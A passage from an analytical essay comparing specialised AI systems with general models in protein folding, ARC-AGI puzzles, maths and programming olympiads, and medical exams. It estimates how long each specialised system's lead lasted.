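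AlQuraishi was shocked that removing the attention over points in space, the part that builds in most about three-dimensional geometry, made almost no difference as long as recycling remained. Accuracy fell considerably only when the researchers removed both. He also says that removing recycling alone did little harm, but Jumper and colleagues say that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy", so he may understate its value. The two parts seem to overlap in function, since repeated passes through the network can largely replace an explicit treatment of three-dimensional space.

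Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, ran a different test on OpenFold, an open-source copy of AlphaFold 2. They took the trained network, bypassed one component at a time in all 48 blocks, and predicted the structures of 154 proteins again. They measured how well the overall shapes agreed using TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. Bypassing triangle attention had little effect on most proteins, while the effect of bypassing triangle multiplication varied widely from protein to protein. Bypassing the feedforward layers, a standard part of every transformer, did the most damage, with a median loss of 0.77 or 0.83 points depending on which table those layers updated.

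Hayes and Krishnan did not retrain the network after each change, so these numbers do not show that the standard parts were responsible for AlphaFold 2's lead. A network will often fail without a part it has learned to depend on, even if another network could have managed without that part from the start. Any transformer would probably do worse with its feedforward layers bypassed. Their result for the related sequences is more informative. When they kept only one kind of attention, which compares different proteins at the same position, the median loss was just 0.09. Much of OpenFold's accuracy depends on evolutionary information, which enters the network as data.

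### Taking the special parts out

If the special parts were indispensable, later systems would have kept them. In fact, developers have removed most of them one at a time.

ESMFold, which Meta released in 2022, dropped the table of related sequences. It gets its evolutionary information from a protein language model, a transformer trained to fill in missing amino acids in a very large number of sequences. It kept the pair representation, though, and apparently needed it. According to *Is attention all you need for protein folding?*, a post on the blog of Oxford's protein informatics group, ESMFold's developers found that removing the pair processing did more harm than replacing the structure module with a trivial one.

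DeepMind made a different cut in AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. It reduced the processing of related sequences to four simple blocks and replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and gradually removes the noise, much as image generators do (Abramson et al., 2024). It left the 48 blocks of pair processing largely unchanged. Pairmixer, a 2026 redesign of these blocks, removes the attention but keeps triangle multiplication.

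Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removes all of these parts. It is a family of models made of standard transformer blocks, with no table of related sequences, pair representation or triangle updates. The largest has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The researchers tested it on 70 proteins from CASP14 and on 183 from CAMEO22, an easier set. The table gives average TM-scores from their comparison.

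| Model | Year | Related sequences | Pair representation | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | yes | yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 2022 | no | yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 2025 | no | no | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 2025 | no | no | 0.803 | 0.611 |

On the easier set, the large SimpleFold model reaches 97% of AlphaFold 2's score. On CASP14, the harder set, it reaches only 85%, slightly above ESMFold. SimpleFold and ESMFold, which don't use related sequences, score similarly on both tests, so much of AlphaFold 2's remaining advantage may come from the related sequences rather than from the triangle updates. This comparison is inconclusive, because the three models also differ in size, training data and training objective.

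SimpleFold is also less general than its name suggests. Wang and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards correct distances between neighbouring atoms. They restricted some of the attention to atoms in nearby amino acids, and they gave the network a rough local structure for each amino acid, computed with rules from chemistry. The model also depends on the same family of protein language models as ESMFold. They removed mainly the compute-heavy components that process pairs of amino acids.

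The training data matter more for our question. The largest SimpleFold model learned from about 9 million structures.

| Source | Structures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | 160,000 | laboratory experiments |
| AlphaFold database, SwissProt part | 270,000 | predictions by AlphaFold 2 |
| AFESM-E | 8.6 million | predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold |

On these figures, about 98% of the structures were predictions from earlier specialised systems. Even in the last stage of training, which used only the higher-quality sources, nearly two-thirds were predictions. Wang and colleagues also trained a mid-sized model on different amounts of data, and it tended to do better as they added predicted structures to the experimental ones.

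AlphaFold 2 also learned from predicted structures, but it had predicted them itself. An earlier version was already accurate after training only on experimental structures, which Jumper and colleagues attribute to built-in assumptions that let the network learn far more from limited data. Vision transformers likewise needed far more data to catch up with a specialised design, but people had to collect the images they trained on. In protein folding, the specialised architecture produced most of the data that the general one later learned from.

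### How long the lead lasted

AlphaFold 2 made its predictions for the CASP14 contest between May and July 2020. Wang and colleagues published SimpleFold in September 2025, and it still had not matched AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 proteins. Taken at face value, the specialised architecture led a general one by more than five years on difficult proteins.

That figure could be too high, because few groups seem to have tried hard to do without the special parts during those years. A standard transformer with access to related sequences might have got closer, and sooner. But there is a stronger reason to think the figure is too low. Part of the specialised system's lead disappeared only because the SimpleFold team could use AlphaFold 2's predictions. Without them, the team would have had 160,000 experimental structures to work from, instead of a total of 9 million structures.

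Soon after the contest, AlQuraishi guessed that academic researchers would have needed ten years to build something as good as AlphaFold 2, with any architecture, while a friend of his guessed two. After reading the full paper, he settled on at least five or six. This is one expert's judgement, which leaves out other companies and covers everything DeepMind did, including the engineering. Later events are only a weak check on it, because rivals could copy the design once DeepMind had published it. Even with that advantage, RoseTTAFold2, a specialised system from 2023, scored 0.802 on the CASP14 proteins in Wang and colleagues' comparison, a little below AlphaFold 2.

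AlphaFold 2's lead outside molecular biology was close to zero. AlphaFold 3 shows that pair processing also works for other molecules, so neighbouring problems benefited somewhat, but triangle updates did not improve chatbots or coding assistants. By the measure used here, AlphaFold 2's selectivity was therefore about as large as its lead of several years in protein structure prediction. It is an exception to the claim in the Forethought footnote but doesn't contradict it, because the claim is qualified with "in most cases".

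### Tiny networks and grid puzzles

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, a benchmark. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape, or to extend a line until it meets an obstacle. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, reports that the average online worker in a New York University study solved 77% of the public evaluation tasks in the original version, ARC-AGI-1. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

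Language models did badly on ARC for years, so it attracted people with other ideas about architecture. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a network of the same name (HRM) with only 27 million parameters. HRM has two parts that pass information back and forth and update at different rates, an arrangement its designers based on the brain. They trained it on about 1,000 examples, without any text. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, more than many commercial language models at the time.

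A few months later, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, got a better result with a simpler design. Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, is a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps three things in memory: the puzzle *x*, its current answer *y*, and a set of working notes *z*. One round of improvement consists of two operations:

*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), repeated several times

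*y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*)

In each of up to 16 rounds, the network *f* first revises its notes using the puzzle and the current answer, then revises the answer using the notes. As in AlphaFold 2's recycling, the network's earlier output is fed back in to be refined. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation that runs the benchmark gave the work first place in its paper awards (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

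TRM's success casts doubt on the original explanation for HRM's. Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the hierarchy that HRM is named for and cut the parameters by about three-quarters, and the score rose. The ARC Prize Foundation had already reached a similar conclusion in August 2025, in *The hidden drivers of HRM's performance on ARC-AGI*. In its ablations, an ordinary transformer of similar size scored nearly as well as the hierarchical network. The outer loop, which feeds the answer back for further refinement, made much more difference. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also reports that later analyses attribute HRM's gains largely to the repetition rather than the hierarchy.

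The foundation found that data augmentation was important too. HRM's developers made many copies of each training puzzle by rotating it, reflecting it or swapping its colours. The copies have different grids but the same underlying rule. Networks of this kind usually use such copies at test time as well. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the network solves every copy, software reverses the rotations and colour swaps, and the grids that come up most often become the final answers. The network learns from augmentation that colour and orientation rarely matter, with no change to its architecture. Wang and colleagues did much the same with SimpleFold when they trained it on randomly rotated proteins.

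HRM's training data also included the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, though not the answers to the test grids. The network learned a separate code for each puzzle, so it could not attempt a new one without more training. The foundation concluded that most of the performance came from training on the evaluation puzzles' examples, and that training on other puzzles added less. A general language model can try to solve an unfamiliar ARC puzzle given in its prompt without more training.

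The next table compares the small networks with general models on ARC-AGI-1. The scores for general models come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and from the ARC Prize Foundation's July 2026 report *Claude Opus 5*. CompressARC, another specialised solver, looks for the shortest description of each puzzle. Different groups ran these tests on different sets of puzzles, so small gaps between scores mean little.

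| System | Date | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 (general) | May 2025 | undisclosed | 21.2% |
| o3-mini, high effort (general) | May 2025 | undisclosed | 34.5% |
| o3, medium effort (general) | May 2025 | undisclosed | 53.0% |
| HRM | June 2025 | 27 million | 40.3% |
| TRM | October 2025 | 7 million | 45% |
| CompressARC | 2025 | 76,000 | 20–34% |
| Claude Opus 5 (general) | July 2026 | undisclosed | 97.5% |

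The small networks beat many general models, but not the best ones. OpenAI's o3 had a higher score on ARC-AGI-1 before either HRM or TRM appeared. TRM's 8% on ARC-AGI-2 would have beaten every general model in May 2025, when none scored above 3%, but xAI's Grok 4 passed 8% in July, three months before TRM appeared. The small networks therefore had no lead time on either test, and by the summer of 2026 general models had nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1.

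General models are now tested on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions. The best score in March had been 0.5%. HRM and TRM turn one grid into another, so they would need substantial changes to play in these environments.

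The small networks did solve these puzzles with very few parameters. That is useful to a laboratory that can't afford to train a large model, although the saving is smaller than it looks. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* points out that a small network can still need a lot of computation when it runs many times on many copies of each puzzle. The design is also not specific to ARC, since with suitable training data both networks can learn to solve difficult Sudokus and find paths through mazes. The architecture seems to favour problems that have a fixed layout, one correct answer and few training examples, and the developer decides which of these a network learns by choosing its training data.

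### What an architecture can favour

AlphaFold 2 and the puzzle networks suggest that an architecture helps with data that has certain properties, whatever the application. AlphaFold 2's pair representation suits any object whose parts have distances between them, including DNA and drug molecules as well as proteins, which is why DeepMind could keep it in AlphaFold 3.

Length is another such property. The pair table grows with the square of the chain's length, and the triangle updates compare every pair with every third element, so their computation grows with the cube. In Jumper and colleagues' timings, a protein of 256 amino acids takes 0.6 minutes and one of 2,500 takes 2.1 hours, which is about 210 times as long for a chain less than ten times the length. Most proteins are short enough for this to be practical. A pair table for a document of 100,000 tokens would have 10 billion cells,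 and language has no triangle inequality to justify the extra computation. The amount of computation is probably much of the reason the triangle updates are selective.

An architecture can also build in a symmetry. Turning a protein around does not change its shape, so a network should treat all orientations alike. The Oxford post explains why a standard transformer finds this hard to learn. Transformers often encode position with sines and cosines, and the attention between two points then depends on the cosine of the difference between their positions. In three dimensions, with differences *dx*, *dy* and *dz*, the simplest version of this is:

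cos(*dx*) + cos(*dy*) + cos(*dz*) ≈ 3 − (*dx*² + *dy*² + *dz*²) / 2

The right-hand side depends only on the distance between the points, as it should, but the approximation holds only when they are close together. For two points 0.2 units apart, the sum on the left is 2.980 whether they lie along an axis or along the diagonal. At 2 units apart, it is 1.58 along an axis and 1.21 along the diagonal, so the network would treat equal distances differently depending on direction. A transformer can learn to correct for this, given enough examples. The post's author guesses that standard transformers can learn the rough arrangement of a protein, but that the finest details will probably still need custom architectures.

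A property of data corresponds to an application when people use data with that property mainly for that application. Protein structure prediction comes close, because it has its own kind of object, a public archive that biologists spent decades filling, and a contest that defined success before DeepMind took part. But the correspondence doesn't extend to particular uses of proteins. Vaccines and many toxins are both made of proteins that obey the same geometry, so an architecture that helps with one will help with the other. Developers who want to separate such uses have changed the training data instead, for example by leaving viral sequences out when training genome models.

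Many of the applications that interest Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt offer even less scope for a specialised architecture. A forecasting system or an assistant for safety research works mostly with text, as do the systems that people would like to delay. Unless such an application turns out to depend on some unusual kind of data, designers can't favour it through the architecture.

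## Specialised systems against general models in mathematics and programming contests

Contest problems in mathematics and programming consist mostly of text, so they have little structure that a special architecture could exploit. Teams that specialised in these contests instead generated practice problems, connected their models to programs that check proofs, and wrote procedures for choosing among thousands of candidate answers. The contests are also useful for measuring lead time, because the organisers set new problems every year and general models can attempt the same ones.

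### A geometry engine and a network that adds points

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school pupils write proofs for six problems over two 4.5-hour sessions. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that attempts only geometry problems.

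AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules of deduction to the facts given in a problem, deriving new facts until it reaches the required conclusion or can derive no more. It often gets stuck because the proof needs a point that isn't in the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and there are infinitely many points to choose from. The language model then suggests a point, and the engine tries again.

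The language model had to learn from examples of useful points, but few geometry proofs existed in machine-readable form, so the researchers generated their own with the engine. They sampled nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, used it to derive what followed, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included added points.

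The researchers then tested several methods on 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards, after translating the problems into the engine's notation.

| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing full proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method (algebraic) | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from human-designed rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

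On these figures, the trained language model added 11 problems to the engine's 14. Later work makes its contribution look smaller. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a purely symbolic system that solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solves 25 of the 30 problems, and choosing them by a heuristic solves 28. Differences between the engines may explain part of this, but a good engine and plenty of search seem to account for most of AlphaGeometry's lead. Such an engine is also very selective. AlphaGeometry's notation cannot express a quarter of the IMO's geometry problems, even excluding the combinatorial ones, and it is no use for algebra.

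### AlphaProof and the 2024 Olympiad

For the other subjects, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A proof in Lean is built through commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof, and if the kernel accepts it, the proof is correct.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain how they turned this into something like a board game, so that they could adapt AlphaZero's learning method to it. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a tactic. Every tactic costs one point, which encourages short proofs. Some tactics split the goal into parts that each need a proof, and the value of the position is then that of the worst part:

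value = min(value₁, value₂, …)

If one part needs three more tactics and the other seven, the position is worth −7. A 3-billion-parameter transformer suggests tactics and estimates this value, and a search procedure uses both to choose which lines to explore.

A prover needs many different theorems to practise on, whereas chess always starts from the same position. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into Lean, with many versions of each and about 80 million in all. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. The main round of reinforcement learning took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's specialised chips for 20 days.

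AlphaProof also trains while it tries to solve the hardest problems. It generates variants of each problem, some simpler and some more general, and practises on them. On two sets of past competition problems, this raised the share solved by 15 percentage points compared with a long search alone.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO. AlphaGeometry 2, an improved geometry system with a Gemini-based language model, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal notation. AlphaProof solved three more, including one that only five contestants had solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le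 and Luong, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solves 84% of the IMO's geometry problems from the past 25 years, up from 54% for the previous version.

The combined score was 28 points, one short of the gold-medal threshold. But people had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, so they would not have scored 28 within the contest's time limit. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, marked the proofs by the IMO's rules.

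### General models catch up

A year later, two language models each scored 35 points with proofs in ordinary language. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's entry, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. The model worked directly from the official problem statements and finished within 4.5 hours. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score under the contest's time limits. *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, calls both general-purpose "reasoning" models.

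Only Google's result was official. IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI did not enter the competition (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025), and former IMO medallists graded its proofs (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). The IMO confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

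Google DeepMind announced its 28 points on 25 July 2024, and OpenAI announced its 35 on 19 July 2025. The specialised systems' lead was therefore at most 12 months, and possibly less, because the IMO takes place only once a year and a general model might have reached 28 points in between. Google DeepMind had already tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems and called the results promising, but gave no score.

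The seven extra points are also weak evidence of how far the general models had overtaken AlphaProof. The gold threshold rose from 29 to 35 between the two contests, so the 2025 problems were probably easier, and both years' systems finished within a point of the threshold. The reduction in time from days to hours and the absence of human translators are better evidence of progress.

The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies announced perfect scores of 42 in July 2026, Huawei with a system called Celia and Xiaohongshu (known as RedNote in English) with dots-note-3.0. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), the American investor Deedy Das said that four other systems had scored 42 in his own test, but AI agents based on Claude had graded them. NVIDIA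 entered a system built on its Nemotron 3 Ultra language model and scored 30, one point above the gold threshold.

| Year | System | Score | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | former medallists |
| 2026 | Celia | 42 | IMO, according to press reports |
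| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO, according to the company and press reports |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | IMO graders |
| 2026 | Four systems tested by Das | 42 | AI agents |

### A hand-designed strategy for programming contests

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared a specialised system with a more general successor on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, and contestants earn points for each subtask they solve within a problem. They may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

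The specialised system, o1-ioi, started from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI gave it further reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems and then wrote a procedure for using it in the contest:

1. The model writes 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also writes programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether those inputs obey the rules of the subtask. OpenAI's software keeps 256 inputs that pass at least 75% of the checks.
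3. The software runs every candidate on these inputs and groups together the programs that give identical outputs. Two programs in a group probably use the same solution, or make the same mistake.
4. Each group receives a score based on a learned estimate of quality, with penalties for failing tests and for earlier submissions from the same group. OpenAI tuned the penalties by simulating past IOI contests.
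5. The software submits the best program from the best group, cycling through the subtasks from the hardest down. Once it has solved an easier subtask, it rejects any program for a harder one that includes it if the two disagree on the easier inputs.

In the live contest, o1-ioi had the same ten hours as the human contestants and scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. OpenAI later tested o3, the next reasoning model, on the same problems. It gave o3 each whole problem, sampled 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

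| System | How OpenAI chose the submissions | Limit per problem | Score (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | at random | 50 | 156 on average |
| o1-ioi | hand-designed procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | most computation | 50 | 395.64 |

The gold threshold was about 360 points. With 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi could pass it, so its candidates already included good programs, and the problem was selecting them. Its elaborate selection procedure scored 57 points more than random choice, a little over a quarter of the 206 points that better selection could have added.

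OpenAI measured the effects of the extra training and the procedure separately on Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers. The original o1 had a rating of 1,673. Extra training on programming problems raised it to 1,807, and adding the full procedure raised it to 2,214. A simple filter that discarded programs that failed the problem's sample tests accounted for 285 of the procedure's 407-point gain. Without the extra training or the procedure, o3 had a rating of 2,724.

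The o3 model learned to do some of the same checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slower but simpler program and compared the two programs' outputs. OpenAI attributes this to larger-scale reinforcement learning. It also reports that o3 beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, without a special strategy. The hand-designed procedure did not carry over to other tasks in this way because it depended on the IOI's subtasks and submission rules.

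The 2024 IOI took place in September and OpenAI published the comparison the following February, so o1-ioi's lead was about five months at most. All the o3 results are OpenAI's own. The company tested o3 on the IOI problems after the contest, using a version whose training data ended before the contest. The comparison does not show how well o3 would have done with the hand-designed procedure.

### How general the winners were

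The general models had specialised training too, so these results are not simply another Bitter Lesson, in which general methods make clever specialised ones obsolete. Luong and Lockhart say that they gave Gemini additional reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, access to a curated collection of good solutions, and hints on how to approach IMO problems. OpenAI also trained its reasoning models heavily on mathematics and code, where a computer can check many of the answers. A general model without that targeted training would presumably have taken longer to catch up.

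This may explain why specialised systems held much shorter leads in mathematics and programming contests than in protein folding or chess, which developers of general models had little reason to work on. The difference fits Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's estimate that leads will be shorter where commercial incentives are strong.

Specialised methods also continued to improve results after 2025. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA got its 30 points. The team trained two specialist versions of Nemotron, one by fine-tuning on about 415,000 examples of writing, checking and repairing proofs, and the other by reinforcement learning. The original model and the two specialists first wrote 384 proofs of each problem. The specialists then judged each proof 16 times independently, and the search ended only if a proof was judged correct all 16 times.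 Otherwise the models used the criticism to revise the best attempts, for up to eight rounds. This is a hand-designed strategy much like o1-ioi's, applied to a newer model.

Another NVIDIA team did the same for programming. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Ultra on solutions to contest problems, which raised its score for a single attempt at the 2025 IOI from 273 to 304 points. They then added GenCorrect, a procedure that generates 200 programs, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses their scores to guide the next round. After five rounds, within the usual limit of 50 submissions, the model averaged 502 points, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

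In Ficek and colleagues' comparison, the general model GLM-5.2 outscored the fine-tuned model, with 396 points in a single attempt. They therefore used GLM-5.2's solutions as training data for the 2026 contest, which raised their own model's single-attempt score to 356. This is the reverse of what happened in protein folding, where a specialised system supplied most of the data for a more general one.

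At the 2026 IOI, the NVIDIA system scored 535.4 points, against 498.27 for the best human contestant. The organisers did not supervise the run or count it officially. Adjusting the system further for this contest seems to have made little difference, since the standard procedure later averaged 521.72 on the same problems, with individual runs between 495 and 545.8. Most of the benefit came from a strategy that works for any contest where a program can submit an answer, see its score and try again.

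Formal proof checkers also remain in use. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in January 2026 OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a specialised system called Aristotle translated the proofs into Lean. Most of the problems were easy by research standards, and some already had published solutions. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) cites a report by the start-up Axiom Math that its formal prover solved every problem in the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Axiom Math also had one of the perfect scores in Das's test.

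NVIDIA's IMO entry shows why people still want such checkers. During the contest, its models estimated that their proofs deserved about 32 points, and a separate panel of AI judges later gave roughly the same score. The official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which both sets of AI judges had credited proofs that earned only one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. Lean's kernel would reject proofs with gaps, but it can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that combines ordinary reasoning with Lean and addresses this problem by adding a final judge, which compares the formal proof with the original problem and the informal argument. That judge is also an AI model, so some uncertainty remains.

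Whether a lead of five or twelve months is worthwhile depends on what someone can do with it. The o1-ioi procedure produced a contest score, which was of little use once o3 had a higher one. A prover like AlphaProof can produce lasting results, because a proof that Lean accepted in 2024 is still correct after general models catch up. If a protective project needs particular proofs by a particular date, a specialised system that can deliver them a year before general models may be enough, provided its developer lets the project use it.

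## Language models trained on medical text

The contest systems owed much of their lead to search and to procedures for choosing among answers. Developers of medical language models have relied more on data. They train a general model further on medical material, hoping that it will learn more medicine. Medicine is a good field for testing this lever because licensing exams provide thousands of questions with agreed answers, and because researchers can often compare a medical model with the exact general model it was built from.

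### Two ways to add medical data

In continued pre-training, developers train the model further on biomedical papers, clinical guidelines and textbooks. This could teach it facts and vocabulary that were rare in its earlier training data. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of medical questions with correct answers. This may add some knowledge, but it also teaches the model the format of exam questions and the kind of answer people want.

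Google's Med-PaLM 2 is an example of fine-tuning. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's training data included 193,000 exam questions and only 64 examples of longer answers to questions from the public. Google gave those 64 examples a quarter of the weight in training.

Neither method adds much if the general model has already learned the same things, which was less of a concern when general models were small. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) say that pre-training on biomedical text clearly helped the first generation of language models, and ask whether it still helps much larger ones.

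### Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

Most of the evidence comes from MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Date | System | Kind | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | general | 67.6% |
| December 2022 | Med-PaLM | medical | 67.2% |
| March 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | medical | 86.5% |
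| March 2023 | GPT-4, simple prompt | general | 81.4% |
| April 2023 | GPT-4-base, simple prompt | general | 86.1% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | general | 90.2% |
| 2024 | Med-Gemini | medical | 91.1% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | general | 96.0% |

The best score before Flan-PaLM was 50.3%, according to *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022). Google then made Med-PaLM by tuning Flan-PaLM on examples prepared by five clinicians. The tuning barely changed the exam score, but doctors rated Med-PaLM's longer answers much higher than Flan-PaLM's.

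Med-PaLM 2 scored 19 points more than Med-PaLM. Google had switched to a better general model, fine-tuned it on medical questions and prompted it more elaborately. In the new prompting procedure, the model wrote 11 explanations of each question, used them all to write 33 revised answers and chose the most common one. This brought the main version of Med-PaLM 2 to 85.4%, and a version fine-tuned only on exam questions reached 86.5%. With a simple prompt containing five solved examples, the main version scored 79.7%, slightly less than GPT-4 did with five examples. Med-PaLM 2's lead over GPT-4 on this exam therefore seems to have depended heavily on its prompting.

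GPT-4 had no special medical training. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) found that with simple prompts it scored higher than the original Med-PaLM and exceeded the pass mark of the official practice exams by more than 20 points. GPT-4-base, a version OpenAI had not yet trained to act as an assistant, scored within half a point of Med-PaLM 2, a difference of about five questions.

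In November 2023 a team at Microsoft, with one member from OpenAI, tried better prompting on GPT-4. Their procedure, Medprompt, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a step-by-step explanation for each question in a separate training set. Software discards the explanation if it leads to the wrong answer.
2. For each exam question, the software finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with their explanations.
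3. GPT-4 answers the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

Medprompt raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% using five model calls per question, compared with 44 for Med-PaLM 2. In a separate test, GPT-4 scored 86.9% when prompted with explanations it had written itself and 83.8% with explanations that clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2.

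Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on 14 March 2023. On 12 April, a general model that OpenAI had not released as a product almost matched its score, and in November the general model GPT-4 overtook it. The lead lasted about one month if we count the near match, and eight months otherwise. GPT-4 had been public since March, so much of the longer period may have been the time it took someone to try better prompts.

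Medprompt took its examples from medical training questions, so the medical data entered through the prompt instead of the weights. The procedure was general, though, and its selectivity for medicine was close to zero when measured in points. Nori and colleagues report that, compared with simple prompts without examples, it raised scores by an average of 7.1 points on medical tests and 7.3 points on tests in subjects such as law, accounting, philosophy and nursing.

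Google's Med-Gemini, which was fine-tuned on medical data and could search the web, narrowly regained the lead in 2024. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI's general reasoning model o1-preview then scored 96.0% without special prompting. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered its score. To check that the model had not just memorised old questions, they also gave it 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 licensing exam, held after the model's training data ended. It scored 98.2%, while human candidates usually need about 80% to pass.

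With general models this close to the maximum, MedQA can no longer show much of a lead for a medical model.

### Comparing medical models with their own base models

Comparing Google's and OpenAI's models can't isolate the effect of medical data, because the models also differed in size, architecture and general training. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) removes these differences by comparing each of seven openly available medical language models with the general model it was made from. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), covers ten such pairs and adds questions about real clinical notes. Both versions also include two pairs of models that can read images.

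A model's score can depend on trivial details of the prompt, such as whether a colon or an equals sign follows the word "Question", so the researchers chose a prompt separately for each model. They tried all 110 combinations of 11 formats and 10 sets of three solved examples, and kept the one that worked best on separate validation questions. For tests without examples, they chose only the format. They counted a win or a loss only if the difference in accuracy was statistically significant, and otherwise recorded a tie.

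The table gives the results of the extended version. Each comparison is between two models on one set of questions, and we calculated the number of comparisons from the models and datasets included.

| Questions | Condition | Comparisons | Medical model wins | Ties | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | no examples | 89 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | three examples | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
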